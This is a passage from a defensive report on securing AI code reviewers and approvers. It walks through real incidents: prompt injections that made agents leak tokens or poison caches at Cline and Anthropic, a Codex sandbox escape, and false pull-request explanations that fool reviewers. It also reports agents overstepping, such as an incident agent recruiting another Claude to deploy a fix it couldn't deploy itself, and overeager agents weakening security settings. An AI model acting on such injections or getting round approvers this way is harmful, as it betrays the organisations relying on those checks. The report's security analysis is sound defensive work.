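Reading the instructions from the base commit is somewhat less convenient, because a developer can't see the effect of a new instruction until it is merged. A company can first test the instruction in a separate repository, where the AI's approval has no effect.

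### Protecting the rules and everything they depend on

A harmful rule still takes effect once someone merges it into the base branch, so a human needs to read each proposed rule first. Extra CODEOWNERS therefore has a built-in list of protected paths. The list includes the CODEOWNERS file, the project's policy file, the configuration of an approval bot named Stampbot, and the files that define GitHub's automated workflows. An organisation can add paths to the list, and an individual repository can't remove them.

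In Extra CODEOWNERS, as in GitHub's own system, a path with no owner in CODEOWNERS needs no code owner's approval, so a company could put its policy file on the protected list and still leave it unprotected by not assigning it an owner. An attacker might move a file out of a protected folder before changing it, so the software checks both the old and the new name. It also refuses to evaluate pull requests with 3,000 or more files, because GitHub lists at most 3,000 and a protected file might be among those left out.

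Finding every file that belongs on the list is harder. Extra CODEOWNERS warns that it can't discover everything a trusted app relies on, and tells organisations to add the app's prompts, rules, generated inputs and decision code themselves, as well as scripts that release or deploy the software. They should review the list whenever the app, a workflow or the approval policy changes. One way is to trace a recent approval backwards and ask which files could have changed the result. In the payments repository, the search would probably start with the policy file and the reviewer's prompt, and might end at a script that removes "generated" files before the AI sees the change. An attacker who could edit that script could hide the account-number library from the reviewer.

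The list also goes out of date when a vendor changes its product. In the same July update, GitHub made Copilot's reviewer read CLAUDE.md, GEMINI.md and REVIEW.md as well as the files it already used. A company that had protected only AGENTS.md and Copilot's own instruction files now had three more file names to protect.

Rewind drafted its lists of protected paths by having an AI model scan every repository and propose which sensitive paths should always require human review. People then went through the proposals one repository at a time, and North writes that they discarded some and added paths the model had missed. This is a sensible division of labor for over 400 repositories, but the quality of the lists depends on the human audit, because an AI that overlooks a sensitive path when drafting the policy might also overlook the danger when reviewing a change to that path.

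Rewind also forbids the reviewer to edit its own prompts or policy. Each change goes through an ordinary pull request, which the AI reviews before a human does. This prevents the reviewer from gradually relaxing its own standards, but it doesn't stop another agent from proposing the same change. Anthropic's incident-response agent, which couldn't deploy a fix itself, asked another Claude to do it. The rule therefore has to cover who approves changes to these files, whoever writes them. Extra CODEOWNERS lets an app write a change to a protected file but requires a human, not an app, to approve it.

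Protected paths take effect only when someone tries to merge a change, so they don't cover an instruction file created on the runner during a job, perhaps by a dependency. NVIDIA recommends monitoring for unexpected file changes, using security software to protect AGENTS.md, and fixing the exact version of each dependency so that a new release isn't installed unnoticed. A fresh runner for every job, like Fin's short-lived containers, stops a file left by one job from reaching the next, unless the agent has saved the instruction to the repository. Similarly, according to *GitInject*, restricting an agent's commands may stop an attack during the review but not a malicious file that the agent leaves for later.

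### Keeping policy outside the repository

Some rules are safer where the repository's developers can't change them. Extra CODEOWNERS keeps its list of trusted apps in a separate repository that belongs to the whole organisation. Each project can choose apps from that list and decide which paths they may approve, within the organisation's limits. Someone who stole a payments developer's account could propose letting the AI approve more of the payments code, but couldn't register a new app to approve it.

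The drawback is that one mistake can affect every project. Anyone who gains the authority to merge changes into the policy repository can extend an app's powers across the organisation. The project therefore relies on GitHub's own code-owner rule to require a human's approval there, rather than letting its own software decide. If someone deletes or renames the policy repository, a pull request that has already passed may keep that result until the service detects the change and checks again.

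Datadog's organisation-wide rules limited what a real intruder could do. Before it approached the issue-sorting agent, hackerbot-claw exploited an ordinary programming error in another Datadog repository and ran its own commands there. Hamsen and colleagues report that the workflow had permission to write to the repository, and that the bot pushed a new branch with a harmless commit. But it could not have changed the main branch, because Datadog's organisation-wide rules require a pull request for that, and another setting prevents automated workflows from approving one. Those settings were not in any file that the bot could edit. The case doesn't show how well the rules would protect against someone with a stolen administrator's account, who could change them.

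Companies can apply the same idea to agents on developers' own machines. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a feature of its coding agent, Codex, in which a second agent decides whether the first may act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it normally works. Developers can write a local policy for the second agent, but their company's managed settings take precedence. A developer in a hurry, or malware on the developer's machine, therefore can't override the company's policy by editing the local one.

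Managed settings control the policy, but not how well the second agent applies it. OpenAI warns that this agent can make mistakes, especially when someone is trying to deceive it, and that it evaluates only actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary. If the coding agent is already allowed to edit a folder that contains an instruction file, it can change the file without the second agent reviewing the change. The company would have to catch it when the developer opens a pull request.

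### Making exceptions expire

According to North, Rewind limits the suppression of warnings to 90 days so that one bad week of reactions doesn't stop the reviewer from reporting a whole class of real problems. The limit also keeps the list of suppressed warnings short. If managers suppressed two warnings a week and never reviewed them, the list would reach 104 after a year without the limit. With the limit and no renewals, it would never exceed about 26.

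But 90 days is a long time for an attacker. Rewind merges more than 2,500 pull requests in that time, and an insider who got the right warning silenced could wait for a busy afternoon to exploit it. A company could set a shorter limit for security warnings than for performance warnings, though it would have to renew them more often. Renewal can also become a habit. A manager who has thirty minutes a week for the whole digest, as at Rewind, will find it easy to renew an old suppression that has caused no visible trouble, even though it is unlikely to cause any until someone exploits it.

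Anyone who switches off the built-in protected paths in Extra CODEOWNERS is asked to record who is responsible, the reason, the replacement safeguard and the date the exception should end. While the paths are unprotected, the service also shows a severe warning at startup and reports the exception in its monitoring data. The protection doesn't return automatically on the end date, so someone has to switch it back on. Rewind's approach is safer in this respect because its warning returns if nobody acts.

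An exception can also be so narrow that it hardly needs an end date. When Codex's reviewing agent blocks an action, the user can approve one retry of that exact action. The approval doesn't cover similar actions, and according to OpenAI, the reviewing agent also reviews the retry and can block it again.

Rewind also allows a small exception within each pull request. An engineer can reply to one of the AI's comments and explain why it isn't a problem, and the AI won't raise a resolved point again. This saves honest engineers from repeating themselves, but it may also let an attacker explain away the comment that flags the attack. An expiry date doesn't prevent this, because the attacker needs the exception for only one pull request.

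## Protecting credentials and limiting what a stolen one can do

A thief who posts approvals with the reviewer's credentials bypasses both the policy file and the model. The damage depends on which credential the thief has, because a reviewer usually uses several and some are far more powerful than others.

### From private key to approval

A thief who copies the token can use it for the rest of that hour, within its permissions. The signed request is dangerous despite its short life, because it proves the identity of the whole app. In the ten minutes before it expires, a thief could exchange it for tokens covering many of the organisations that have installed the app. The key is even more dangerous, because it never expires and, as GitHub warns, gives access to every account where the app is installed.

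GitHub allows an app to have up to 25 keys so that its owner can replace one without downtime. A key that an engineer generated for a test two years ago and left on a laptop still works, so the owner should delete any keys that nobody uses.

Some reviewers run as jobs on GitHub's runners and get credentials through OpenID Connect, without ever holding a private key. The job requests a signed statement from GitHub that names the workflow and the repository, and an outside service checks the statement and returns a credential. Anthropic's GitHub agent uses this method by default to get an installation token from Anthropic's server. The runner has no long-lived key to steal, but anyone who obtains the job's means of requesting the statement can complete the same exchange.

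An agent may also act for a particular person, using a user access token that allows only what both the app and that person may do. The token normally lasts eight hours, but a refresh token can renew it for six months. The person's login therefore needs protection too. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious HEIF Upload Reached OpenAI’s Internal GitHub, Researchers Reveal* (2026) describes an attack that began with a malicious image uploaded to Discourse, a forum program. The researchers got past OpenAI's single sign-on and reached an internal repository through a connected Codex account.

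A token's permissions determine what a thief can do with it. An app needs the "Contents" permission to read or push code and, according to GitHub, a separate "Workflows" permission to edit the files that define automated jobs. Write permission on pull requests lets an app submit reviews.

### Private keys within reach of strangers' code

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Kudelski Security obtained the private key of CodeRabbit, the most installed AI coding app on GitHub's marketplace. Amiet (2025), in *How We Exploited CodeRabbit*, explains that the service ran dozens of conventional code-checking tools alongside its model. One tool could load extra code named in a project's settings file. The researchers signed up for a free trial and opened a pull request containing such a file in their own repository, and CodeRabbit's production server ran the code. The environment variables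 of the process that ran it, which are settings a program receives when it starts, included the private key, a database password and the keys for several model providers.

CodeRabbit ran a tool that could execute strangers' code in a process that held CodeRabbit's secrets. The model wasn't at fault. The AI reviewer posted a comment calling the hostile code a critical security risk while the server was running it.

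The app had over 80,000 installations and could change code, pull requests and issues. Amiet says it could reach a million repositories, but that was the total CodeRabbit advertised, and it probably included repositories on GitLab and elsewhere that a GitHub key can't access. The researchers tried the key on only a few installations to avoid disrupting the service.

CodeRabbit switched off the tool and replaced its credentials within hours of the report. The company already had an isolated environment for such tools, but this one was running outside it. CodeRabbit moved the tool inside, checked for others running outside, and automated the enforcement.

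*How We Exploited Qodo* (Amiet, 2026) reports a similar weakness in Qodo Merge Pro, a code reviewer with over 15,000 installations. A settings file in the repository under review could copy the server's environment variables into a comment, including a key with administrator rights over a Qodo account on Amazon Web Services. Amiet reported this in April 2025, and Qodo issued a fix the next day. Months later, Amiet found a way to run code on the production server and obtained the same key, which Qodo had not replaced.

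Qodo replied that the key was for a development environment with no customer data. Amiet sent the company a list of secrets and machines, some with "prod" in their names, and Qodo said those were misnamed. Outsiders can't settle that disagreement, but customers were at risk either way, because the production server had write access to their repositories and an intruder there wouldn't have needed the Amazon key. Qodo had fixed all the flaws by October 2025.

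Qodo's first fixes blocked particular attacks without removing the cause. In the open-source version of the product, Qodo banned certain settings from comments, but Amiet got around the ban twice by using other features of the same software library. Qodo eventually switched those features off.

### Taking over a job's identity

*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes a flaw in Anthropic's GitHub agent that an attacker could exploit without a private key. The agent was supposed to start only for users with write access, but it also accepted requests from any GitHub App, on the assumption that an administrator had installed it. But anyone can create an app and use it to open an issue in a public repository. The text of the issue could trick Claude into revealing the credentials the job used to request its signed statement. The attacker could then get a token from Anthropic's server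 that allowed changes to the repository's code and workflows.

Each token covered one repository, but Anthropic ran a similar workflow in the repository that held the agent's own source code. An attacker could have altered the agent there and so reached every project that used it. RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and four days later Anthropic stopped apps from starting the agent by default. Closing related routes took until April. According to RyotaK, version 1.0.94 contains the fixes, so a company that updated only to 1.0.74 for the tool-list flaw needs to update again.

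RyotaK's attack was a demonstration, but attackers had exploited variants of a related misconfiguration before the article appeared in June. That misconfiguration let any GitHub user start the agent, and it was present in Anthropic's example workflow, which many projects had copied.

OpenAI had a comparable workflow in its Codex repository. It passed the text of new issues to a Codex agent that suggested labels, and any GitHub user could start it. Worty and Madder (2026), in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, say they gained control over publishing Codex on npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. In *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, a more cautious account for the Russian news site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) writes that the researchers made an agent run commands, escaped its sandbox and read two of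 the job's tokens from the memory of the program controlling the runner. But they did this in their own test environment and did not release a malicious version of Codex.

The researchers also tested the escape with a sandbox that let the agent write to its working folder, while OpenAI's public configuration used a read-only one. The later steps of the attack depended on planting files in a cache, which GitHub had made harder in June. Nobody has shown that the full attack would have worked on the live repository, but the way in was real enough for OpenAI to replace the agent in its workflow with a plain request to a model that has no tools for running commands.

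### The theft at Cline

An attacker published an unauthorised version of the coding agent Cline. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) traces the incident to a workflow that Cline added on 21 December 2025, in which Claude sorted incoming issues. Any GitHub user could start the workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run commands on the workflow's runner.

The sorting job could not change the code and had no publishing token. But it and the job that released a new version every night shared a cache, where jobs save files for later jobs to reuse. An attacker could use a hidden instruction to make Claude plant a harmful file there. The release job would then run the file with access to the company's publishing tokens.

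The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem on 1 January. Cline did nothing until Khan made it public on 9 February, then removed the workflow within 30 minutes. It tried to revoke the exposed npm token but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February, someone used the exposed token, which still worked, to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source project. Cline withdrew that version about eight hours later.

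The harm was small because the attacker chose a harmless addition. Cline compared the published packages with its source code and found no other unauthorised release and no change to the repository. But the token was within reach for 58 days, and in that time a thief could have published something far worse. The sorting job had read-only access to the code, which kept the attacker from changing the repository. It didn't protect the tokens, because the cache connected the job to a more powerful one.

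### Keeping long-lived keys away from untrusted material

The app's private key should never be on a machine that opens strangers' pull requests. GitHub recommends keeping it in a key vault, a service that signs requests with the key but never releases it. Wilcox (2026), whose employer runs GitHub Apps on a large scale, says engineers should move a new key into the vault as soon as they generate it, because GitHub delivers it as a file on someone's computer. After that, the reviewer's software should never load the key itself, though Wilcox says many teams still let it.

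If CodeRabbit's server had kept its signing key in a vault, the intruder could have requested signatures while inside the server but could not have copied the key. Fixing the flaw would then have ended the intruder's ability to make new tokens. Preventing the process that reads pull requests from requesting signatures would be safer still. A small separate service that never reads pull requests can request signatures and give the reviewer a token for the current job.

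Hiding a key from the agent but leaving it on the same machine is a weaker measure. Anthropic responded to RyotaK's reports partly by removing secrets from the environment variables of programs that Claude starts, which blocks an easy way to read them. In the Codex demonstration, the tokens were already absent from the agent's environment, but the researchers found them in another process's memory. *GitInject* found that keeping GitHub's token out of the fetched code stopped only three of nine attacks.

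A vault also needs protection from whoever can change its access rules. The Amazon key that Amiet obtained from Qodo had administrator rights, so it gave access to the account's stored secrets as well as its servers. Extra CODEOWNERS recommends letting the running service read only the secrets it needs. A company should check who else can read them, including cloud administrators and any automated job that runs with administrator rights.

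### Asking for a narrow token

The reviewer's software should request a token limited to one repository and the permissions it needs. A developer who forgets to set these limits will see no error, because an unrestricted token also works. GitHub's reply lists the token's permissions and, where applicable, its repositories, so the software can check them and stop before starting a review if the token is too broad. GitHub documents both the request and the reply.

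A new token lasts an hour, which is long enough for five changes to go live one after another at Intercom's average pace of 12 minutes from merge to production. GitHub advises apps to reuse a token until it expires, for speed, but also lets them cancel it early. If a review takes four minutes and the software cancels the token as soon as the review finishes, a thief has at most four minutes to use it. With many repositories, the company would need a separate token for each review, which means more requests to GitHub.

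Cline now applies the same principle to releases, publishing to npm only through workflow identity and keeping no long-lived publishing token. If it had done so earlier, an attacker inside the release job could still have published a version while the job ran, but could not have come back with a saved token eight days after the workflow was removed.

However, this doesn't make a release trustworthy. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten malicious versions of a package that all had valid provenance, the signed record of where a release came from. Provenance can show which workflow published a package, but not whether an attacker had interfered with that workflow. The registry can have flaws too. Adebayo's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (2026) describes one in npm's system for publishing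 through workflow identity. It involved slugs, the short names used in web addresses. GitHub tells app developers to identify accounts by their permanent numbers because names can change.

### Separating the job that reads from the job that writes

An AI reviewer can be split into two jobs that run on separate machines. The first passes the pull request to the model but has no credential that can write to GitHub. The second receives a short result, checks it with ordinary code and posts the approval, without passing the pull request's text to a model. If a hidden instruction takes over the model, the attacker controls the result but has no access to a token that could push code.

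The result has to be narrow as well. For a payments reviewer, it might be limited to "approve" or "send to a human", plus comments that the posting job treats as plain text. The posting job should take the pull request's number and latest commit from GitHub rather than from the model, because a hijacked model could name a different pull request and have the trusted job approve it. The job should also refuse to post if the commit has changed since the review began.

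GitLab treats certain lines in a comment as commands, including one that approves a change. Amiet showed that an attacker could trick the open-source version of Qodo's reviewer into posting that line, which GitLab then carried out with the reviewer's permissions. The attacker could therefore get a change approved without stealing a credential. The posting job should remove such lines from anything a model has written before publishing it.

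The split also fails if the reading job can change something that a more powerful job later uses. In Cline's case this was the cache, and in another of RyotaK's attacks it was an issue. A job with permission to edit issues could leak its token to an attacker. The attacker could then wait for a trusted developer to mention Claude in an issue and rewrite the text before a second, more powerful workflow read it. That workflow would treat the attacker's words as the developer's. Anthropic has since made the workflow ignore issues and comments edited after it starts.

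GitHub has partly blocked attacks through the cache for all projects. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), a job can no longer save to the main branch's cache if outsiders can trigger it and it runs in the main branch's context. Cline's sorting job met both conditions. GitHub says companies can now also set cache access for each job, but the safest course for a job with publishing credentials is to use no cache at all, as Cline has done.

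Another change in June concerns workflows that run with a repository's own token and secrets when an outsider opens a pull request. If such a workflow fetches and runs the outsider's code, that code gets the same privileges. GitHub (2026) announced that the newest version of its standard tool for fetching code blocks the common forms of this mistake. Workflows that fetch code some other way still need checking by hand.

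A company can also stop strangers from starting the job. GitHub now lets administrators centrally list who may trigger workflows, which would override a careless setting in one project. This doesn't suit a public project that wants every outsider's change reviewed. RyotaK, who had reported about 50 ways around Claude Code's permission system by June, advises against letting users without write access start the agent, even when it has few permissions.

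Limiting an agent's credentials doesn't make its verdict on a change more reliable. An attacker who deceives the agent can still get the change under review approved, but can't use the same deception to publish a package or rewrite another repository.

### Restricting outgoing traffic

An attacker who finds a secret on a runner still has to send it somewhere they can retrieve it. At CodeRabbit, the researchers' code sent the environment variables to a server they controlled. Amiet recommends letting tools that handle strangers' code connect only to approved addresses, or giving them no network access if they don't need it.

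Machines that GitHub provides don't restrict outgoing connections by default. Since 2024, companies have been able to place them in a private network on Microsoft's Azure cloud and apply their own rules, according to GitHub (2024). In March, GitHub (2026) announced a built-in firewall that would run outside the machine, so that even an attacker with full control of the machine couldn't switch it off. GitHub aimed to offer a preview within six to nine months.

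Other companies sell similar protection, including StepSecurity, whose tool blocks outgoing connections. Writing for StepSecurity, Kurmi (2026) reports that the GhostAction campaign stole more than 3,000 secrets through malicious workflows and that another campaign, Megalodon, took secrets from 5,500 public repositories. Kurmi argues that blocking outgoing connections determined whether an attack became an incident or a near miss. StepSecurity has an interest in that claim, but the mechanism is sound when secrets are sent to an unknown server.

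Restricting network connections wouldn't have helped in several of the cases above. Qodo's secrets appeared in a comment on GitHub, and Claude could reveal secrets by editing an issue or through a public summary of its work. At Cline, the harmful file passed between two jobs inside GitHub. Most reviewers need a connection to GitHub, so a rule that allows the connection also allows these leaks.

Splitting the work into two jobs allows a stricter firewall rule. A trusted job fetches the code and posts the result, so the job that runs the model needs to reach only the model provider, and the firewall can block everything else, including GitHub. The company still has to trust that an attacker can't send information out through the provider's own service.

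### Approving without the power to change code

An AI reviewer that can also push code can both write and approve changes. GitHub doesn't let the author of a pull request approve it, but a thief who controls such a reviewer can get around this. The thief can add a harmful change to someone else's open pull request and then approve it as the reviewer, because the person who opened the pull request still counts as its author. GitHub has an optional rule that someone other than the last person to push must approve the latest changes, and it should be on wherever an app can both push and approve.

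It is better not to give the reviewer both. CodeRabbit's and Qodo's apps each had permission to change code, so someone who stole either app's credentials could have pushed commits to customers' repositories or replaced the files in their published releases. Replacing a release can harm users without any pull request or approval. Neither app could edit workflow files, though, so stealing further secrets would have been harder.

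Before installing a code-review app, a company can read its list of permissions and ask the vendor why it needs write access to code. The app may need that access for an optional feature, such as committing the fixes it suggests. If the vendor later adds a permission, GitHub asks existing customers to accept it, and the app keeps its old permissions until they do. The company should read that request as carefully as the original list.

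GitHub counts an approval towards the required number only if the reviewer has write permission, so a company should use a trial repository to test whether GitHub counts one from an app that can write to pull requests but only read code. If it doesn't, the app can report its verdict as a required check instead, or the company can let the app keep write access to code and use branch rules to stop it from pushing to the main branch. Branch rules are weaker because they don't protect other branches or published releases.

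If the company also has a coding agent, the agent needs its own app and key. Storing both keys on one server would let a single intruder take both.

### Accepting a check only from the expected app

A thief may also need to fake a passing test, which is possible if the repository's rules identify the required check only by name. CodeRabbit's app had permission to report test results, so in a repository with such rules, anyone holding the app's key could have approved a pull request and reported that its tests had passed.

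Tying each required check to the app that should report it prevents this. The setting is easy to miss because a rule without it works normally until somebody exploits the omission.

Extra CODEOWNERS gives its running service fewer permissions than its GitHub app has. GitHub offers an app as the expected source of a check in an organisation's rules only if the app has permission to write commit statuses. The project therefore registers the app with that permission but leaves the permission out of the tokens its service uses. Someone who steals one of these tokens can't use it to report commit statuses, but someone who steals the app's private key can create a new token that includes the permission.

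The project also guards against a bot that copies a trusted reviewer's name. Before counting an app's approval, it compares the bot's numeric ID and exact login with the organisation's list, and separately looks up which app has that name on GitHub.

Choosing an expected app gives less protection for tests that run on GitHub Actions, GitHub's own automation service, because results from every workflow come from that same app. Someone who can add a workflow might be able to give a job the same name as the real test and have it pass immediately. For those checks, the company also needs to protect the workflow files or run the most important tests in a service with its own app.

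### Three thieves at the payments company

The payments company's reviewer runs as an app that is installed on 60 repositories and can change code and pull requests, but not workflow files. A thief steals one of its credentials at 18:00 on a Friday, and nobody notices until 09:00 on Monday, 63 hours later. The table compares three credentials the thief might have. The write token can change code but not pull requests, and the approval-only token can write to pull requests but only read code. Both cover only the payments repository.

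| | App private key | One-hour write token | Approval-only token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories within reach | 60 | 1 | 1 |
| Time available | 63 hours | 1 hour at most | 1 hour at most |
| Push code to an unprotected branch | Yes | Yes | No |
| Replace files in a published release | Yes | Yes | No |
| Approve a pull request | Yes | No | Yes |
| Get a harmful change approved | Add it to a colleague's pull request, then approve it | Add it to a pull request that already has approval, if old approvals remain valid | Approve it, if somebody else has already proposed it |

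As a rough measure, multiplying repositories by hours shows that the key gives the thief 3,780 repository-hours and each token gives at most one. This measure ignores what the thief can do in each hour, and a prepared attacker needs very little time. If a harmful pull request is already waiting, a thief with an approval-only token can approve it within seconds.

A thief with that token still needs the harmful pull request. Anyone could have opened one in a public repository, but the payments repository is private, so the thief would also need an employee's account or a dishonest employee. Stealing the token and stealing an account would be separate obstacles only if the same intrusion couldn't expose both credentials.

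If GitHub enforces human approval on the refund code, the thief would again target the account-number library. The company still requires a person to merge the change, and if branch rules enforce this, the thief has to wait for someone to do it. But if an engineer had turned on auto-merge for the pull request, an approval from the stolen credential could meet the last requirement, and the change would merge while everyone was away.

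The company should therefore ask for approval-only tokens and also remove the app's own permission to change code. A narrow token limits a thief who steals that token, but not one who steals the private key, which can be used to make new tokens with every permission the app has. If the app can't change code, a thief with the key could still approve pull requests in all 60 repositories over the weekend, but couldn't change any code. Engineers would then have to apply the reviewer's suggested fixes themselves.

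## Keeping a malicious change from being approved

An attacker who can't change the reviewer's rules or steal its credentials can still submit a harmful change and try to persuade the reviewer to approve it. The attacker writes both the code and the title, description and comments that explain it. Stronger models are harder to fool, but every model can be fooled, so a company also has to limit what a deceived reviewer can approve.

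### Harmful code with a plausible explanation

Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026), in *SEVRA-BENCH*, measured how far a false explanation can sway an AI reviewer. They reversed real security fixes from open-source projects, so each pull request would bring back a known vulnerability. They presented the changes under 15 kinds of false description, such as a routine clean-up or a change that colleagues had already agreed on. The reviewer could search the repository before deciding, and its instructions didn't mention security. The test covered eight models and about 1,000 pull requests. To make the test hard, the researchers kept only pull requests that had fooled at least one of the two smallest models.

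Reviewers often rejected code under one description and approved identical code under another. The most effective descriptions cited something the reviewer couldn't check, such as an approval in an earlier discussion or a requirement of other software. The weaker models rejected fewer than 35% of the harmful changes with such descriptions. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, did better overall but was still vulnerable to invented approvals. When the harmful changes that got past it this way came with a different description, GLM-5 rejected over 80% of them. False claims that the code contradicted were less effective. Even the small GPT-5.4-nano often noticed when a description mentioned new tests that weren't in the pull request.

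Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 resisted best, and about a quarter of Opus 4.7's reviews called the pull request a deception. But both models tended to describe the programming mistake without explaining what an attacker could do with it. When the mistake was using memory the program had already released, Opus 4.7 rejected the change on security grounds in only 30% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 20%. This matters if the reviewer's software treats security flaws more seriously than ordinary bugs.

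Each pull request in this test got only one review, so the attacker couldn't learn from a rejection. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Agrees Too Much* that a persistent attacker got 32 of 33 known flaws past two popular AI reviewers. When the code author's explanation was withheld, the reviewers caught the flaw in every case where that explanation had caused them to miss it.

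Without the explanation, a reviewer doesn't know what a change is meant to do, so it can't tell when the change does something else. A company could run one review with the explanation and one without, and send the change to a human if either review finds a problem. Melo and colleagues suggest that the reviewer first list the author's claims and then check each one against the code, the tests and the project's history. Some of these checks don't need a model. If a description mentions an earlier approval, ordinary code can check on GitHub whether it exists and who gave it.

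### Vercel's two labels

Vercel's model rates how risky a change is and doesn't check whether the code is correct. It should label changes to authentication, payments, stored data, security or infrastructure HIGH, which sends them to a human reviewer. It should label changes to things like styling, documentation and tests LOW, and Vercel's agent then approves them.

In the process Vercel describes, ordinary code first removes invisible characters, which can carry hidden instructions. A Gemini model then reads the pull request's title, description and changed lines. It must quote from the changed lines and give its reasons before it states a label, so that it examines the evidence first. If the label is LOW, ordinary code approves the pull request. If it is HIGH, the code posts a warning comment. If the model fails or returns anything else, the pull request goes to a human.

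Some rules apply regardless of the model's output. A pull request that changes 100 or more files is always rated HIGH, and changes to paths with an owner in CODEOWNERS always need a human reviewer. Pull requests from authors Vercel doesn't yet trust, such as first-time contributors, get a label but never automatic approval.

The model has no tools, so it can't run commands, open files or contact other services. An outsider who hides an instruction in a pull request therefore can't use the model to reach a credential, as an attacker could at Cline. At worst, the instruction can make the model produce the wrong label. But without tools, the model also can't check the claims of the pull request's author against the rest of the repository. In the test by Melo and colleagues, GPT-5.5 used such checks heavily and rejected many pull requests whose descriptions didn't match the code.

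Vercel tuned the classifier to err towards HIGH, but the model labels a change LOW if it finds no evidence of risk. This default is fine for cosmetic changes, such as a new shade of grey, but dangerous when the harm depends on code outside the changed lines. At the payments company, an attacker might alter how the library pads short account numbers, and nothing in the changed lines would show that the refund code relies on that padding.

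### What a wrong label lets through

A successful attack gets a harmful change approved as LOW risk, and the change does as much damage in production as it would have with the right label. Vercel says the worst result is "one low-risk PR getting auto-approved", but that would be a reassuring limit only if the attacker couldn't affect the label, which is what the attacker is trying to falsify.

The classifier also makes mistakes when nobody is known to be deceiving it. Vercel reports that the classifier flagged 92% of security changes as HIGH, so it labelled the other 8% LOW. In a repository that received 25 security changes a week, it would label two of them LOW. Some of these changes might still go to a human because they touch paths with an owner, but Vercel doesn't say how many.

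Once deceived, the classifier is limited only by the fixed rules, so it can approve any change from a trusted author that affects fewer than 100 files and no path with an owner. Vercel's rule about authors, like the trusted-author rule tested in *GitInject*, stops outsiders but not a thief using an established employee's account. The file limit is little obstacle, since a backdoor may need only a few lines in one file.

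The published design also doesn't limit an attacker to one pull request. A disguise that works once will probably work again, and an attacker could spread a harmful change over several requests that each look innocent. A company could cap the number of AI approvals each author receives in a day, but a low cap would also delay its most productive engineers. Assigning owners to more of the sensitive paths is a better remedy because it directly reduces what a wrong label can let through, though it requires more human reviews.

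Vercel's results so far don't test this limit. Engineers reverted none of the 671 LOW pull requests that skipped human review, and Vercel calculates that the true revert rate is unlikely to exceed 0.6%. This is good evidence about ordinary mistakes but weak evidence about well-hidden backdoors, which engineers wouldn't revert unless they noticed them.

### Rewind's specialists and deterministic gate

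Rewind asks its models to find problems instead of assigning a label. According to North, more than a dozen specialist reviewers read the change at the same time, each looking for one kind of problem, such as a security flaw, a dangerous database change or a test that doesn't check the new behavior. Each must consider what users would see go wrong if the change were faulty, and may not report style issues. They give every problem a severity and a confidence score.

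A deterministic gate, which is ordinary tested code and not a model, then uses these findings to approve the pull request, return it to the author for fixes or send it to a human. An engineer can also require human review by leaving a comment.

Rewind doesn't assume that a small change is safe. In North's example, a twelve-line database change could lock a table with 50 million rows and take the service down, whereas 3,000 lines regenerated by a program may carry almost no risk. The gate has an upper limit of about 10,000 lines only because no reviewer can keep track of more.

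| | Vercel's classifier | Rewind's panel |
|---|---|---|
| What the models decide | How risky the change is | What might go wrong in production |
| What they return | LOW or HIGH | Findings, with severity and confidence |
| What always goes to a human | 100 or more files, paths with an owner, untrusted authors | Protected paths, changes over about 10,000 lines |
| What happens if the models find nothing wrong | Approval | Approval |

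The gate makes Rewind's decisions predictable, because the same findings always lead to the same verdict and an auditor can read the rules. A hidden instruction to approve a change also can't produce an approval directly, since no specialist can approve changes. The attacker has to make the specialists leave problems out of their findings. If they all do, the gate will approve the change.

The account-number library would probably be safer with Rewind's panel than with Vercel's classifier. One specialist might flag the altered padding, another the lack of a test covering it, and a third the refund code's dependence on the library. The attacker has to get past every specialist that would otherwise flag a problem, which is much harder than fooling one model unless the specialists tend to miss the same things.

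Anthropic also uses several narrow reviewers and requires them to write a proof that each finding is valid. Clinton reports that the share of pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% as the company gained confidence in the findings. Anthropic estimates that its current automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. The rest, which the reviews would have missed, were accidents that nobody had tried to hide.

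Rewind's panel offers less protection after its first review. When an author pushes a fix, the AI normally checks only whether the fix resolves the earlier findings. North writes that this makes a second review about ten times cheaper and prevents endless arguments. But the new commits may contain more than the fix, and the engineer has to decide whether to request another full review. It would be safer to have ordinary code trigger a full review whenever new commits touch lines unrelated to the earlier findings.

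Rewind also has Copilot review changes, but Copilot's findings don't affect the verdict. The company had tried making Copilot a required check, but it held up good changes with a standard message that it couldn't review them. Dropping the requirement was reasonable, though the company could instead have ignored that message and still sent a change to a human when Copilot reported a serious security flaw.

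### How often an AI approver refuses

OpenAI has published refusal rates for Auto-review, an AI approver that its own staff use every day. Auto-review is a second agent that decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox, so it approves an agent's actions rather than code changes. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI gave this decision to a separate agent because the agent doing the work is under pressure to finish it and may treat a required approval as an obstacle.

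Auto-review rarely refuses actions in normal use. In OpenAI's illustration of 10,000 actions, 720 needed approval and Auto-review refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

OpenAI also tested Auto-review on synthetic cases that it should refuse. It refused 99.3% of the actions that resulted from prompt injection, but only 90.3% of those in which an overeager agent went too far on its own, for example by weakening a security setting. Overeager actions therefore got through about 14 times as often.

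The 99.3% figure covers only attacks that run an outsider's code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues include other attacks, such as deleting or tampering with data, the figure drops to 90.2%, though they consider most of the additional misses not very serious. The lower figure is probably the better guide for a company considering an AI code reviewer, because a malicious change can do harm without sending data anywhere.

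A high score on prepared cases also doesn't show how the approver will respond to someone trying to deceive it. OpenAI had people and AI systems attack Auto-review, and they found ways to mislead it into approving commands. PromptArmor's *Codex 'Auto-review' Agent Runs Malware* describes a demonstration in which text hidden in an outsider's GitHub issue led Codex to request a malicious installation, which Auto-review then allowed.

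Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review isn't designed to stop an agent that deliberately hides its intentions. Such an agent could make a harmful request look routine, or do the harm inside the sandbox, where it needs no approval.

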